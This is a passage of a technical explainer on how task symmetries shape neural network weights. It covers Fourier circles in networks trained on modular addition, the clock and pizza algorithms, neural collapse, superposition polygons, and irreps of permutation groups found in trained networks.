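Each of the 24 people has a separate input, so the inputs don't indicate that Colin and Alfonso have anything in common. These inputs feed six neurons, and the relationship inputs feed another six. Two more hidden layers lead to the 24 outputs. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts about the two families for 1,500 passes, with weight decay, and then looked at the weights from the people to their six neurons.

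One neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not respond to this distinction, so their weights for a person and for that person's counterpart in the other family were similar. This is about the simplest case of a Fourier transform on a group. The group has two elements, "leave everyone in place" and "exchange the families". Any two weights can be written as their average plus or minus half their difference, and these two parts correspond to the group's two irreps. The average was the main part in most neurons, while the difference was the main part in the nationality neuron.

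Another neuron encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family. No neuron encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because each of the twelve relationships already fixes the sex of the answer. For example, an aunt is a woman regardless of whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship neurons did encode the sex of the answer. If the task had included a relationship like "spouse", the sex of the first person would have been useful. So the weights reflect the distinctions that the questions depend on, and can leave out other properties of the people.

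Because counterparts share most of their weights, learning a fact about one family also changes the network's answers about the other. Hinton tested this on the four facts left out of training. One run got all four right, and a second, started from different random weights, got three. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only the success on all four. In every test case, the output for the right person's counterpart in the other family was also slightly active, as one would expect if the two families share weights.

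Four facts and two runs are not much evidence, though. Hinton also didn't train a network on two families with different trees, so the results don't show how much the matching family helped and how much regularities within each family helped.

Hinton noticed that weight decay sometimes gave two neurons very similar weights, each half as large as a single neuron would need. This regularity, which had nothing to do with families, was an early observation of the effect of parameter symmetry that Ziyin later analysed.

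### Operations that ignore the order of their inputs

Whether a network has to learn that addition is commutative depends on its design. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares several designs for addition modulo 59. In each, one table converts both inputs into vectors of 128 numbers. One design adds the two vectors, which discards the order of the inputs even before training. Another joins them end to end into one vector of 256 numbers. The next layer has separate weights for each half, so this design, unlike the first, can learn commutativity during training.

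With separate weights, one might expect the left and right tables of a trained network to be equal. They need not be. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gives explicit weights for adding n and m modulo p with neurons that square their input. Before squaring, the total in neuron k is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}n+\varphi_k\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}m+\psi_k\right)$$

The two tables are waves of the same frequency, but each has its own phase, or starting angle. If the phases differ, swapping n and m changes the total. Squaring it produces several waves, one of which is

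$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m)+\varphi_k+\psi_k\right)$$

and swapping n and m leaves this one as it was. The remaining waves depend on n − m or on one input alone. With suitable phases they cancel when the output adds up all the neurons, which leaves the output symmetric.

We can look for this symmetry in the weights by checking whether both tables of each neuron have the same frequency. *Assign and Add* (2026) looks for waves of this form in a transformer that adds numbers and variables. We can also compute the dot products between symbols in the left table, summed over all neurons, and compare them with those from the right table. The two sets of dot products match if every neuron has a partner with the two tables swapped.

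Neither check is conclusive, because the input tables are compatible with both addition and subtraction. Squaring also produces a wave in n − m with phase φₖ − ψₖ, and output weights with that phase would select the difference instead of the sum. Any test therefore has to include the output weights.

Tests can also examine what passes between layers. In the transformer of *Assign and Add*, an attention layer passes information about the two numbers to the layer that does the arithmetic. This information is close to the sum of two vectors, one computed from each number with the same weights, and swapping the numbers does not change such a sum. The match is much closer than for randomly shuffled numbers.

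An even easier test is to give the network (x, y) and then (y, x) and compare the two sets of predicted probabilities. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) compare them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets are identical, and track it during training. The right transformation depends on the task. Subtraction is not commutative, but x − (−y) = y − (−x), so one has to swap the inputs and reverse their signs. Similarly, x + xy + y can be treated as multiplication of shifted numbers, because it equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1.

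### Does commutativity make a task easier?

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, measured how much of a table of examples a transformer needs before it can fill in the rest. Operations unaffected by the order of the inputs, such as x + y, xy and x² + xy + y², tended to need less data than similar operations that are affected, such as x − y, x/y and x² + xy + y² + x. The researchers suspected that the architecture was partly responsible, since a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring the inputs' positions.

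There is a good argument that shared weights are essential to this effect. The symbols are arbitrary labels, so renaming every right-hand input y as −y turns subtraction into addition. In a network with separate embedding tables for the left and right inputs, this renaming only reorders the rows of the right-hand table. Random starting weights are equally likely in either order, so the two tasks must be equally hard for such a network on average. The same argument applies to x² + xy + y² + x, because shifting the two inputs by suitable amounts turns it into x² + xy + y² plus a constant, modulo 97. The commutative versions must therefore be easier because both inputs use the same embedding, so the swap needs no renaming.

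Swapped pairs in the training data can also help because, if training covers a random half of the table, about half of the unseen sums appear in the training data with their inputs swapped. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed this overlap by keeping only pairs in which the first number is larger. For addition modulo 53, with half of the remaining pairs used for training, accuracy on unseen pairs peaked at 0.85.

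However, removing the twins also halves the number of examples. To compensate, the experiment used addition modulo 75, which has about as many pairs in one order as addition modulo 53 has in both. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below 1. With modulus 53 and 80% of the pairs used for training, the network did generalise. Much of the loss therefore came from having fewer examples. The rest could be due to the missing twins, although changing the modulus also changes the task.

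Parts of a network trained on one commutative operation may also be reusable for another. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) proposes training a transformer on one commutative operation, freezing its middle block, and training only the embedding and the final classifier on another. This is based on a theorem that all commutative operations share a general form in which both inputs have equal coefficients. On this view, the frozen block would hold what the operations have in common, while the embedding would hold what is specific to each.

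### Renaming every symbol

Some tasks don't depend on which symbols are used. After reading "a b … a", a model should predict b, because b followed a earlier, and after "u v … u" it should predict v for the same reason. The rule stays the same when the symbols are consistently renamed, so a model that has learned it can apply it to symbols it has never seen.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows what this symmetry does to the weights. The analysis also allows for lasting associations between symbols, so that "Alan" might usually be followed by "Turing" but in some documents by "Baker". In the main case, each common symbol has exactly one partner, and a renaming is allowed if it keeps partners together. Three pairs of symbols have 48 such renamings, which form the same group as the 48 rearrangements in the mirror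 detector.

Some weight matrices have one entry for each ordered pair of symbols, such as the part of an attention head that compares one symbol with another. If allowed renamings leave the matrix unchanged, an entry can depend only on whether the two symbols are identical, partners or unrelated. A vocabulary of 1,000 symbols has a million ordered pairs, but the matrix can contain only three different numbers. If the embedding vectors add up to zero, the number for unrelated symbols drops out, leaving a mixture of the identity matrix **I**, which matches each symbol with itself, and a matrix **C**, which matches each symbol with its partner.

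A similar argument applies to positions. Musat and colleagues put random gaps between the relevant blocks of text, so absolute positions carry no information. The only useful matrices are those that pick out the same position or a position a fixed number of places earlier in the same block. Later layers can apply the same few operations to whatever earlier heads have copied. In a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, 28 numbers describe all the attention and output weights of this kind.

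The main theorem resembles the rule that gradient training preserves a symmetry of the starting weights. If the weights start in this reduced set, training with the gradient averaged over all possible data keeps them there. The proof assumes that the embeddings and the matrices with which heads copy information are fixed. It doesn't show that weights from outside the set move towards it, but in the experiments, randomly initialised weights became aligned with the set during training.

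Four of the 28 numbers account for most of the two-layer model's behaviour. Three of them form an *induction head*, a pair of attention heads that finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came next. These three correspond to looking one place back, matching the current symbol with an earlier one, and copying the result to the output. The fourth is the amount of **C** in the output weights, which lets the model predict the memorised partner. Musat and colleagues trained a model in which they reset everything except these four numbers after each step, and it learned in much the same way as the full model.

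The model memorised each symbol's usual partner first, which slowed its learning of the induction head. Suppose 10% of the symbols are too rare to memorise and the common ones depart from their usual partner 20% of the time. Once the model has memorised the partners, it makes mistakes on only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of the examples, and the theory predicts that the gradient for the induction head shrinks to about 28% of what it would have been. Repeating the relevant pair in the text increases the gradient in proportion to the number of repeats. A three-layer model can build an induction head from any two of its layers, and which two it used depended on the starting weights.

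The reduced set can also help in interpreting a trained model. For a task with two look-ups in a row, Musat and colleagues projected the trained weights onto the set and removed every component that made no difference to performance. The remaining components showed the operation each head performs, along with a few extras that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant symbols. The method only works if the symmetry is known in advance, because **C** is built from a known list of partners.

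One of the theorem's assumptions can only be approximately true. It requires the embeddings of the common symbols to be perpendicular to each other and to add up to zero, which is impossible for nonzero vectors. For the embeddings to add up to zero, the angle between them has to be more than 90 degrees, though with 1,000 symbols about 90.06 degrees is enough. The difference from 90 degrees is large when there are only a handful of symbols, as in the last layer of a typical classifier.

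### Interchangeable classes

A classifier has one vector of output weights for each class. The class names are arbitrary, and if each class has the same number of examples, the classes' roles may be interchangeable. Late in training, the output weight vectors of such classifiers often point in equally separated directions, and the activity for examples of each class gathers around a single point in the matching direction. This pattern is called *neural collapse*.

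The angle follows from two facts. By symmetry, the K weight vectors have the same length, say 1, and every pair has the same cosine c. They also add up to zero, because adding one fixed vector to all of them raises all logits equally and doesn't change the probabilities, so weight decay removes any such shared part. The squared length of their sum is therefore

$$0=\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\Big\|^2=K+K(K-1)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

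For K = 4 this means 0 = 4 + 12c, so c = −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5 degrees. Any two of the vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) meet at this angle, and the four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each of the 24 ways to rename the four classes corresponds to a rotation or reflection of this tetrahedron.

Unequal classes destroy most of this symmetry. If two classes are large and two are small, only 4 of the 24 renamings leave the problem unchanged. A simplified model that can be solved exactly shows the effect. In this model the activity in the last hidden layer is free to take any value for each example, and the objective is half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights and activities. The weight vectors of different classes are then perpendicular, and a class with n examples has a vector of squared length √n − λ, or zero if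 that is negative. Measured from the average of the four vectors, the angles are:

| Examples per class | λ | Two large classes | Large and small | Two small classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | any with non-zero weights | 109.5° | 109.5° | 109.5° |
| 100, 100, 4, 4 | 1 | 124° | 113° | 65° |
| 100, 100, 4, 4 | 2 | 127° | 117° | 0° |

The weights for the large classes move apart, and those for the small classes move together. In the last row, the two small classes have identical weights, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Cross-entropy loss gives different numbers, but the angles can still reflect how many examples each class had, which is a property of the training data and not of the task.

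Balanced classes do not guarantee equal angles either. In addition modulo 97, every answer is equally common, but the output weights usually form the circle that Tan and colleagues compared with the equal-angle arrangement. The classes are not freely interchangeable, because renaming the answers arbitrarily would break the arithmetic that connects them to the inputs. Shifting all the answers by the same amount preserves that arithmetic if one input shifts to match.

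### Polygons from features that have nothing to do with each other

K vectors need K − 1 dimensions to all be at equal angles to one another. When a network has fewer dimensions, it can keep only part of the symmetry. *Toy models of superposition* are small networks built to study this situation. They are trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. When the features are equally important and each is rarely active, a model with two dimensions often represents them as vectors pointing to the corners of a regular polygon.

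With five features the polygon is a pentagon. Suppose the model multiplies the input x by a matrix W with two rows and restores it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is an arrow to one corner, each arrow has squared length 1.447, and each entry of b is −0.447. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours are 72 degrees away and get 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0. The other two features get negative totals, which ReLU turns into 0, so the model restores the input perfectly.

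This arrangement fails if features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows are 144 degrees apart and partly cancel, so the outputs for both features are 0, while feature 2, whose arrow lies between them, wrongly gets an output of 0.447. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If some features are more important or more frequent than others, the features are no longer interchangeable and the polygon can become irregular.

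The five features are interchangeable, so all 120 ways of renaming them leave the problem unchanged, but only 10 of these are rotations or reflections of a pentagon. In four dimensions, the features could all be equally far apart, and their arrangement would keep all 120 symmetries.

A ring of evenly spaced vectors is thus not enough to identify clock arithmetic, because five unrelated features can also form one. The order around the ring is more informative. Counting rotations and reflections as the same order, five unrelated features can appear around the ring in 12 orders, and training from a new random start may produce a different one. Only two of these orders fit addition modulo 5: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 2, 4, 1, 3.

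## Circles in the weights of networks that add modulo a number

The order around the ring matters because a network can add numbers by adding angles, as when a clock hand turns.

### Addition modulo 5, step by step

Each input number enters the network as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. In the idealised solution, the embedding maps this vector to the number's coordinates on a few circles. For addition modulo p, the number a has coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) on the circle with frequency k.

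The network then needs the coordinates of the sum. If α and β are the angles of the two inputs, these are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Both formulas multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Weighted sums alone can't do that, so the network needs a nonlinearity. Squaring is enough, for example, because (u + v)² contains the term 2uv.

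The output weights for each possible answer c hold the coordinates of c on the same circles. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding them up gives the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. Over all the chosen frequencies, and up to a scaling factor, this makes

$$\text{logit}(c)=\sum_k 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term is the character of a rotation, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the rotation is the identity.

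Take 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. At frequency 1, the inputs lie at 216 and 288 degrees, with coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The two formulas turn these into (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point at 144 degrees, where the number 2 lies. The logits are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −1.62 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | 2 | −1.62 | 0.62 |
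| Both together | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the answers next to it on the circle score almost as high. Those answers are far from the right one on the circle for frequency 2, so adding that frequency makes all the wrong answers score equally low. The probability of the right answer rises from 64% to 97%.

With more numbers, the points on a single circle sit closer together. For addition modulo 113, one frequency gives the right answer a logit of 2 and the nearest wrong answer 1.997.

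The task's symmetries lead to logits of this form. Adding h to either input adds h to the right answer. If the logits follow this rule exactly, the logit of c for inputs a and b equals the logit of c − a − b when both inputs are 0, so it depends only on a + b − c. A Fourier transform expresses any such function as a sum of sines and cosines. Reversing the signs of a, b and c is another symmetry of the task, and it rules out the sines. The symmetries do not determine how many frequencies a network uses or how much weight each one gets.

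### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out this algorithm from a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually became almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

Only six of the 56 frequencies had sizeable components in the embedding. The rest of the network made significant use of five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The combined weights from the neurons to the 113 logits could have had up to 113 independent directions, but ten were enough to reproduce them with an error below 0.55%. These ten were a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

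The activations fitted the formulas too. The cosine or sine of the sum's angle explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity along each of the ten directions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance. A weighted sum of cosines of a + b − c, one for each of the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

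A pattern in weights or activations may have no effect on the output, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity instead, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

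Five frequencies are enough because few wrong answers are close to the right one on several circles at once. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would have a logit of 10, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, would have logits of about 5.2.

This evidence shows what the finished network computes. As *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out, it doesn't explain why training finds Fourier weights, a question addressed in a later section.

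### Weights that one can write down

For a simpler network, Gromov gave an explicit solution in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. As described in the previous section, each neuron squares the sum of a wave in a with phase φ and a wave in b with phase ψ, which produces a wave in a + b with phase φ + ψ. In Gromov's solution, the neuron's output weight for c is a wave with that same phase. Multiplying the two waves, with w = 2πk/p, gives

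$$\cos\big(w(a+b)+\varphi+\psi\big)\cos\big(wc+\varphi+\psi\big)=\tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b+c)+2\varphi+2\psi\big)$$

The first term on the right contains no phase, so it is the same for every neuron with this frequency and adds up. The second term and all the others that squaring produces contain a phase, so they nearly cancel if the phases are random and there are many neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) gives a compact version of this argument.

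Gromov's trained networks came close to this solution. Their output phases nearly equaled the sum of their input phases, even when trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. They also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs with random phases, since training can adjust the phases to cancel better.

If both inputs use the same table, then φ = ψ, and three squaring neurons per frequency can cancel every term that contains a phase. With phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, their outputs add up to

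$$3\cos^2\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor is a side effect of sharing the table, and it weakens the signal when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also favours two wrong answers, 2a and 2b. For 1 + 3 modulo 5, with both frequencies, the right answer scores 1.5, the answers 2 and 1 score 0.25 each, and the remaining two score −1 each (up to a common scale). The network still answers correctly, but it needs larger weights to give the right answer a high probability.

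He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons with a shared table on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, all 11 frequencies occurred, and each output phase was twice the input phase, as the formula requires. They then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. The network remained perfectly accurate with |x| or x², but its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of random guessing, with x or x³. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions of x cancel across the neurons, so the network relies on |x|, which, like squaring, gives the same result for a total and its negative.

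In some trained networks, the waves are less smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports ReLU networks whose input weights resemble a square wave, with almost all of them taking one of two values. The main Fourier components of these weights still follow the phase rule.

### Why commutative groups give circles

Circles are enough because modular addition is commutative. In a representation ρ of a commutative group, the matrices ρ(h) all commute with one another. If ρ is irreducible over the complex numbers, Schur's lemma implies that each ρ(h) is a multiple of the identity. Each ρ(h) therefore maps every line through the origin to itself, so ρ can be irreducible only if it is one-dimensional.

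For addition modulo n, each element therefore corresponds to a single complex number. Adding n copies of 1 gives 0, so the complex number for 1 must equal 1 when raised to the power n. Exactly n complex numbers satisfy this condition, and they are evenly spaced around the unit circle. Each one corresponds to a frequency. In real-valued weights, the frequencies k and n − k combine into one circle, except in the constant and alternating cases already seen on the twelve-hour clock.

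The same argument covers other commutative groups, but one has to know the group to see the circles. For example, the numbers 1 to p − 1 form a group under multiplication modulo a prime p. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents 1 and 2 to get 2³, which is 3. Multiplication of these numbers modulo 5 is therefore addition modulo 4, with each number relabeled by its exponent.

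According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), an earlier study found that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies, without any clear pattern. This would be expected if the Fourier transform follows the usual order of the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* instead uses the waves that suit multiplication, which are regular in the exponents.

### Clock and pizza

Two networks with similar circles may still compute the sum differently. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the *clock*, and describe an alternative called the *pizza*. Instead of multiplying coordinates, a pizza network averages the two embedding vectors. On the circle with frequency k, the midpoint between a and b is

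$$\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

So the midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum's angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 and the midpoint of 11 and 2 both lie at 15 degrees, with the second further from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, for both. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

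Doubling an angle might seem to require multiplication, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting logits are

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

whereas the clock's logits lack the first factor. The weak point of the pizza is a pair of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On the twelve-hour clock, 0 and 6 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. A network can get around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

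Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add modulo 59. The first always gave both inputs the same attention, which left it with no easy way to multiply them. The second could learn how much attention to pay to each. Both had circular embeddings, but several measurements separated them:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
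| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embedding vectors. In a pizza, only the sum of the vectors matters, so changing either one has the same effect and the value is 1. In a clock, the effect of changing the first vector depends on the second. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mostly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

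Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The first network's accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The second network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the first network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

The pizza algorithm has only part of the task's symmetry. Swapping a and b leaves its logits unchanged. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b changes the logits, because they depend on a − b, even though the correct answer stays the same. A network can therefore answer every sum correctly without its logits having the full symmetry of addition.

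Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become clocks. Some networks seemed to lie in between, possibly with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

Many networks had no clear circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The test is strict, because an embedding fails if it mixes two frequencies along one direction. But some embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these shapes for future work.

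### Are they really different algorithms?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues that the clock and the pizza are much more alike than these measurements suggest. The argument starts from the two phases in Gromov's neurons, one for each input. These phases determine how the totals that all neurons of one frequency receive before the nonlinearity vary with the inputs. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, the totals depend only on the sum of the two embedding vectors, and the input pairs fill a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the totals depend on the position of each input separately, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions here.

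Across hundreds of networks, the phases were nearly equal with both constant and learned attention. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues published had a disc in its first layer, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. The torus appeared in the design that joins the two embedding vectors end to end. Neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance always distinguished the two kinds of transformer.

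On this view, every design approximates the same map from a torus to a circle, and the disc is a flattened torus. This fits the formulas above. With independent phases, the neurons in Gromov's solution cancel the terms that depend on a − b, but with equal phases the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) remains.

The paper concludes that the pure clock does not occur in practice. This is convincing for the first layer of neurons in most of these networks, but with learned attention, a few neurons also received a wave in a + b, so the attention layer had already done some of the multiplication. The two kinds of transformer also had clearly different typical values of gradient symmetricity, though their ranges overlapped. The networks seem better described as a range, with outputs that depend on a − b to different degrees, than as two separate algorithms or a single one.

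*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a more general description based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be determined from its remainders for divisors without common factors. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the number that all the cosets share.

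The integers modulo a prime such as 59 have no useful cosets, but a neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers that are close together on its circle. The paper calls the set of these numbers an *approximate coset*. In both clocks and pizzas, neurons with different frequencies give different approximate cosets, which overlap most strongly at the right answer.

The paper also estimates how many frequencies are needed if they are chosen at random and contribute equally, with each cosine adding at most 1 to a logit. For a modulus of 59, four frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other. For a modulus of 5,900, eight are enough for a lead of more than 0.8. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every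 frequency, and the researchers do not know why adding an embedding or more layers reduces the number so much.

When the modulus was 66, which does have useful cosets, all the designs preferred frequencies that match those cosets exactly. This supports the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem, but the description covers so many detailed computations that it cannot replace an analysis of how a particular network forms its logits.

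### What a circle can establish

A circle with the numbers in the right order is strong evidence of a cyclic structure. Of the roughly 10⁷⁸ orders in which 59 numbers can lie around a circle, only 29 fit addition modulo 59, one for each frequency. The frequency a network uses gives no information about the task, because multiplying every number by the same non-zero factor keeps correct sums correct.

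A circle does not identify the operation, even when the symbols on it are in the right order. Hwang and Park found roughly circular embeddings for six operations, including addition, subtraction, multiplication and (x + y)². They also trained networks to predict the distance between two points on various graphs, including a ring. The embeddings recovered the shape of the graph, so a ring of symbols can come from a task that involves no addition.

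As with addition and subtraction, the output weights can help identify which operation a network has learned. In Gromov's networks, the input weights for (n + m)² had the same form as those for n + m, and only the output weights differed. But a network can give wrong answers even when its weights all follow the phase rule. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, networks trained on data with many wrong labels got only 0.40% of the answers right, but idealised networks built from their phases reached an accuracy of 95.8%. The original weights therefore contained most of what was needed for addition.

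## Matrices in the weights when the order of inputs matters

The sum of two angles is the same in either order, so circles alone cannot solve a task in which a∘b and b∘a can differ. For such a task, the weights need irreps made of larger matrices. Researchers have found these irreps in trained networks, but they disagree about whether the networks use them to multiply matrices.

### Two groups of six elements

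The numbers 0 to 5 under addition modulo 6 form a group with six elements, as do the shuffles of three objects. A table with one weight per element has six entries for either group, but the Fourier transform divides them up differently.

An irrep of size d consists of matrices with d² entries. The top-left entry has a value for each group element, so it is itself a table of |G| numbers, and so is every other entry. Over the complex numbers, and in suitable coordinates, the tables from all the entries of all the irreps are perpendicular to one another, and every possible table is a weighted sum of them. There must therefore be exactly |G| of them:

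$$|G|=\sum_\rho d_\rho^2$$

| | Addition modulo 6 | Shuffles of three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the irreps | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |

A non-commutative group always has an irrep of size greater than one. If all its irreps had size one, each would assign the same number to a∘b and b∘a. Every table is a weighted sum of irreps, so every table would also have equal entries at a∘b and b∘a. But a table can have a 1 at a∘b and zeros everywhere else, so a∘b and b∘a would have to be the same element for every a and b, and the group would be commutative.

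For three objects, the character of the irrep of size two is 2 for the identity, 0 for each of the three swaps, and −1 for each of the two shuffles that move all three objects. Two different swaps a and b, as symmetries of a triangle, are reflections in mirrors 60 degrees apart, so a∘b and b∘a turn the triangle by 120 degrees in opposite directions.

We can score each possible answer c by the character of a∘b∘c⁻¹. If c = a∘b, then a∘b∘c⁻¹ is the identity, so the score is 2. If c = b∘a, then c⁻¹ = a∘b, so a∘b∘c⁻¹ is a turn of 240 degrees and the score is 2cos 240° = −1. The table also shows the *sign irrep*, which assigns 1 to even shuffles and −1 to odd ones.

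| Possible answer | a∘b | b∘a | Identity | Each swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign irrep | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Irrep of size two | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| All three irreps, weighted by size | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign irrep has the same value for a∘b and b∘a, but the irrep of size two can give them different matrices. The last row includes the trivial irrep, which adds 1 to every score.

### An algorithm that multiplies matrices

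Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compute this score in three steps:

1. The input tables turn a and b into the entries of the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(a∘b).
3. The output weights for c contain the entries of ρ(c⁻¹), and the logit of c is the trace of ρ(a∘b)ρ(c⁻¹).

The third step needs no further nonlinearity, because the trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a∘b):

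$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a\circ b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\sum_{i,j}\rho(a\circ b)_{ij}\,\rho(c^{-1})_{ji}$$

For addition modulo 113, the three steps reduce to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. A network that uses several irreps adds their characters, each of which is largest at the right answer.

The second step is difficult because a neuron can only apply ReLU to a sum. For the sign irrep, four neurons are enough. If s and t are the signs of the two inputs, each either 1 or −1, then

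$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)=|s+t|-|s-t|=2st$$

Chughtai and colleagues could read this computation directly from a trained network's weights. For larger matrices, they tested whether the ReLU neurons' activity contains the product, but did not work out how the neurons multiply the matrices.

### A network that combines shuffles of five objects

Their main network learned S₅, the group of all 120 shuffles of five objects. Its irreps have sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares sum to 120. One of the two size-4 irreps, the *standard irrep*, comes from the 5×5 matrices that reorder five coordinates. These matrices all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and their action on the other four dimensions is the standard irrep.

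The character of the standard representation is the number of objects that a shuffle leaves in place, minus one. For a candidate answer c, the character of a∘b∘c⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that a∘b and c send to the same place, minus one. With five objects, the right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

The network used only the standard irrep and the sign irrep. Each embedding table could have had up to 120 independent directions but had only 17, of which 16 came from the entries of the standard irrep and one from the sign irrep. The standard irrep accounted for 93.0% of the variance in the embeddings and the sign irrep for 6.95%. Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked with the standard irrep and seven with the sign irrep, while two were always off. The characters of the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

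The product was a small part of the neurons' activity. In the standard neurons, the separate entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for about 77% of the variance, and the entries of ρ(a∘b) for only 11%. Chughtai and colleagues then changed parts of the computation to see which of them affected the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000024 |
| Remove the standard irrep's ρ(a∘b) from the neurons' activity | 7.55 |
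| Remove the sign irrep's ρ(a∘b) from the neurons' activity | 0.0009 |
| Keep only the part of the output weights outside both irreps | 4.80 |
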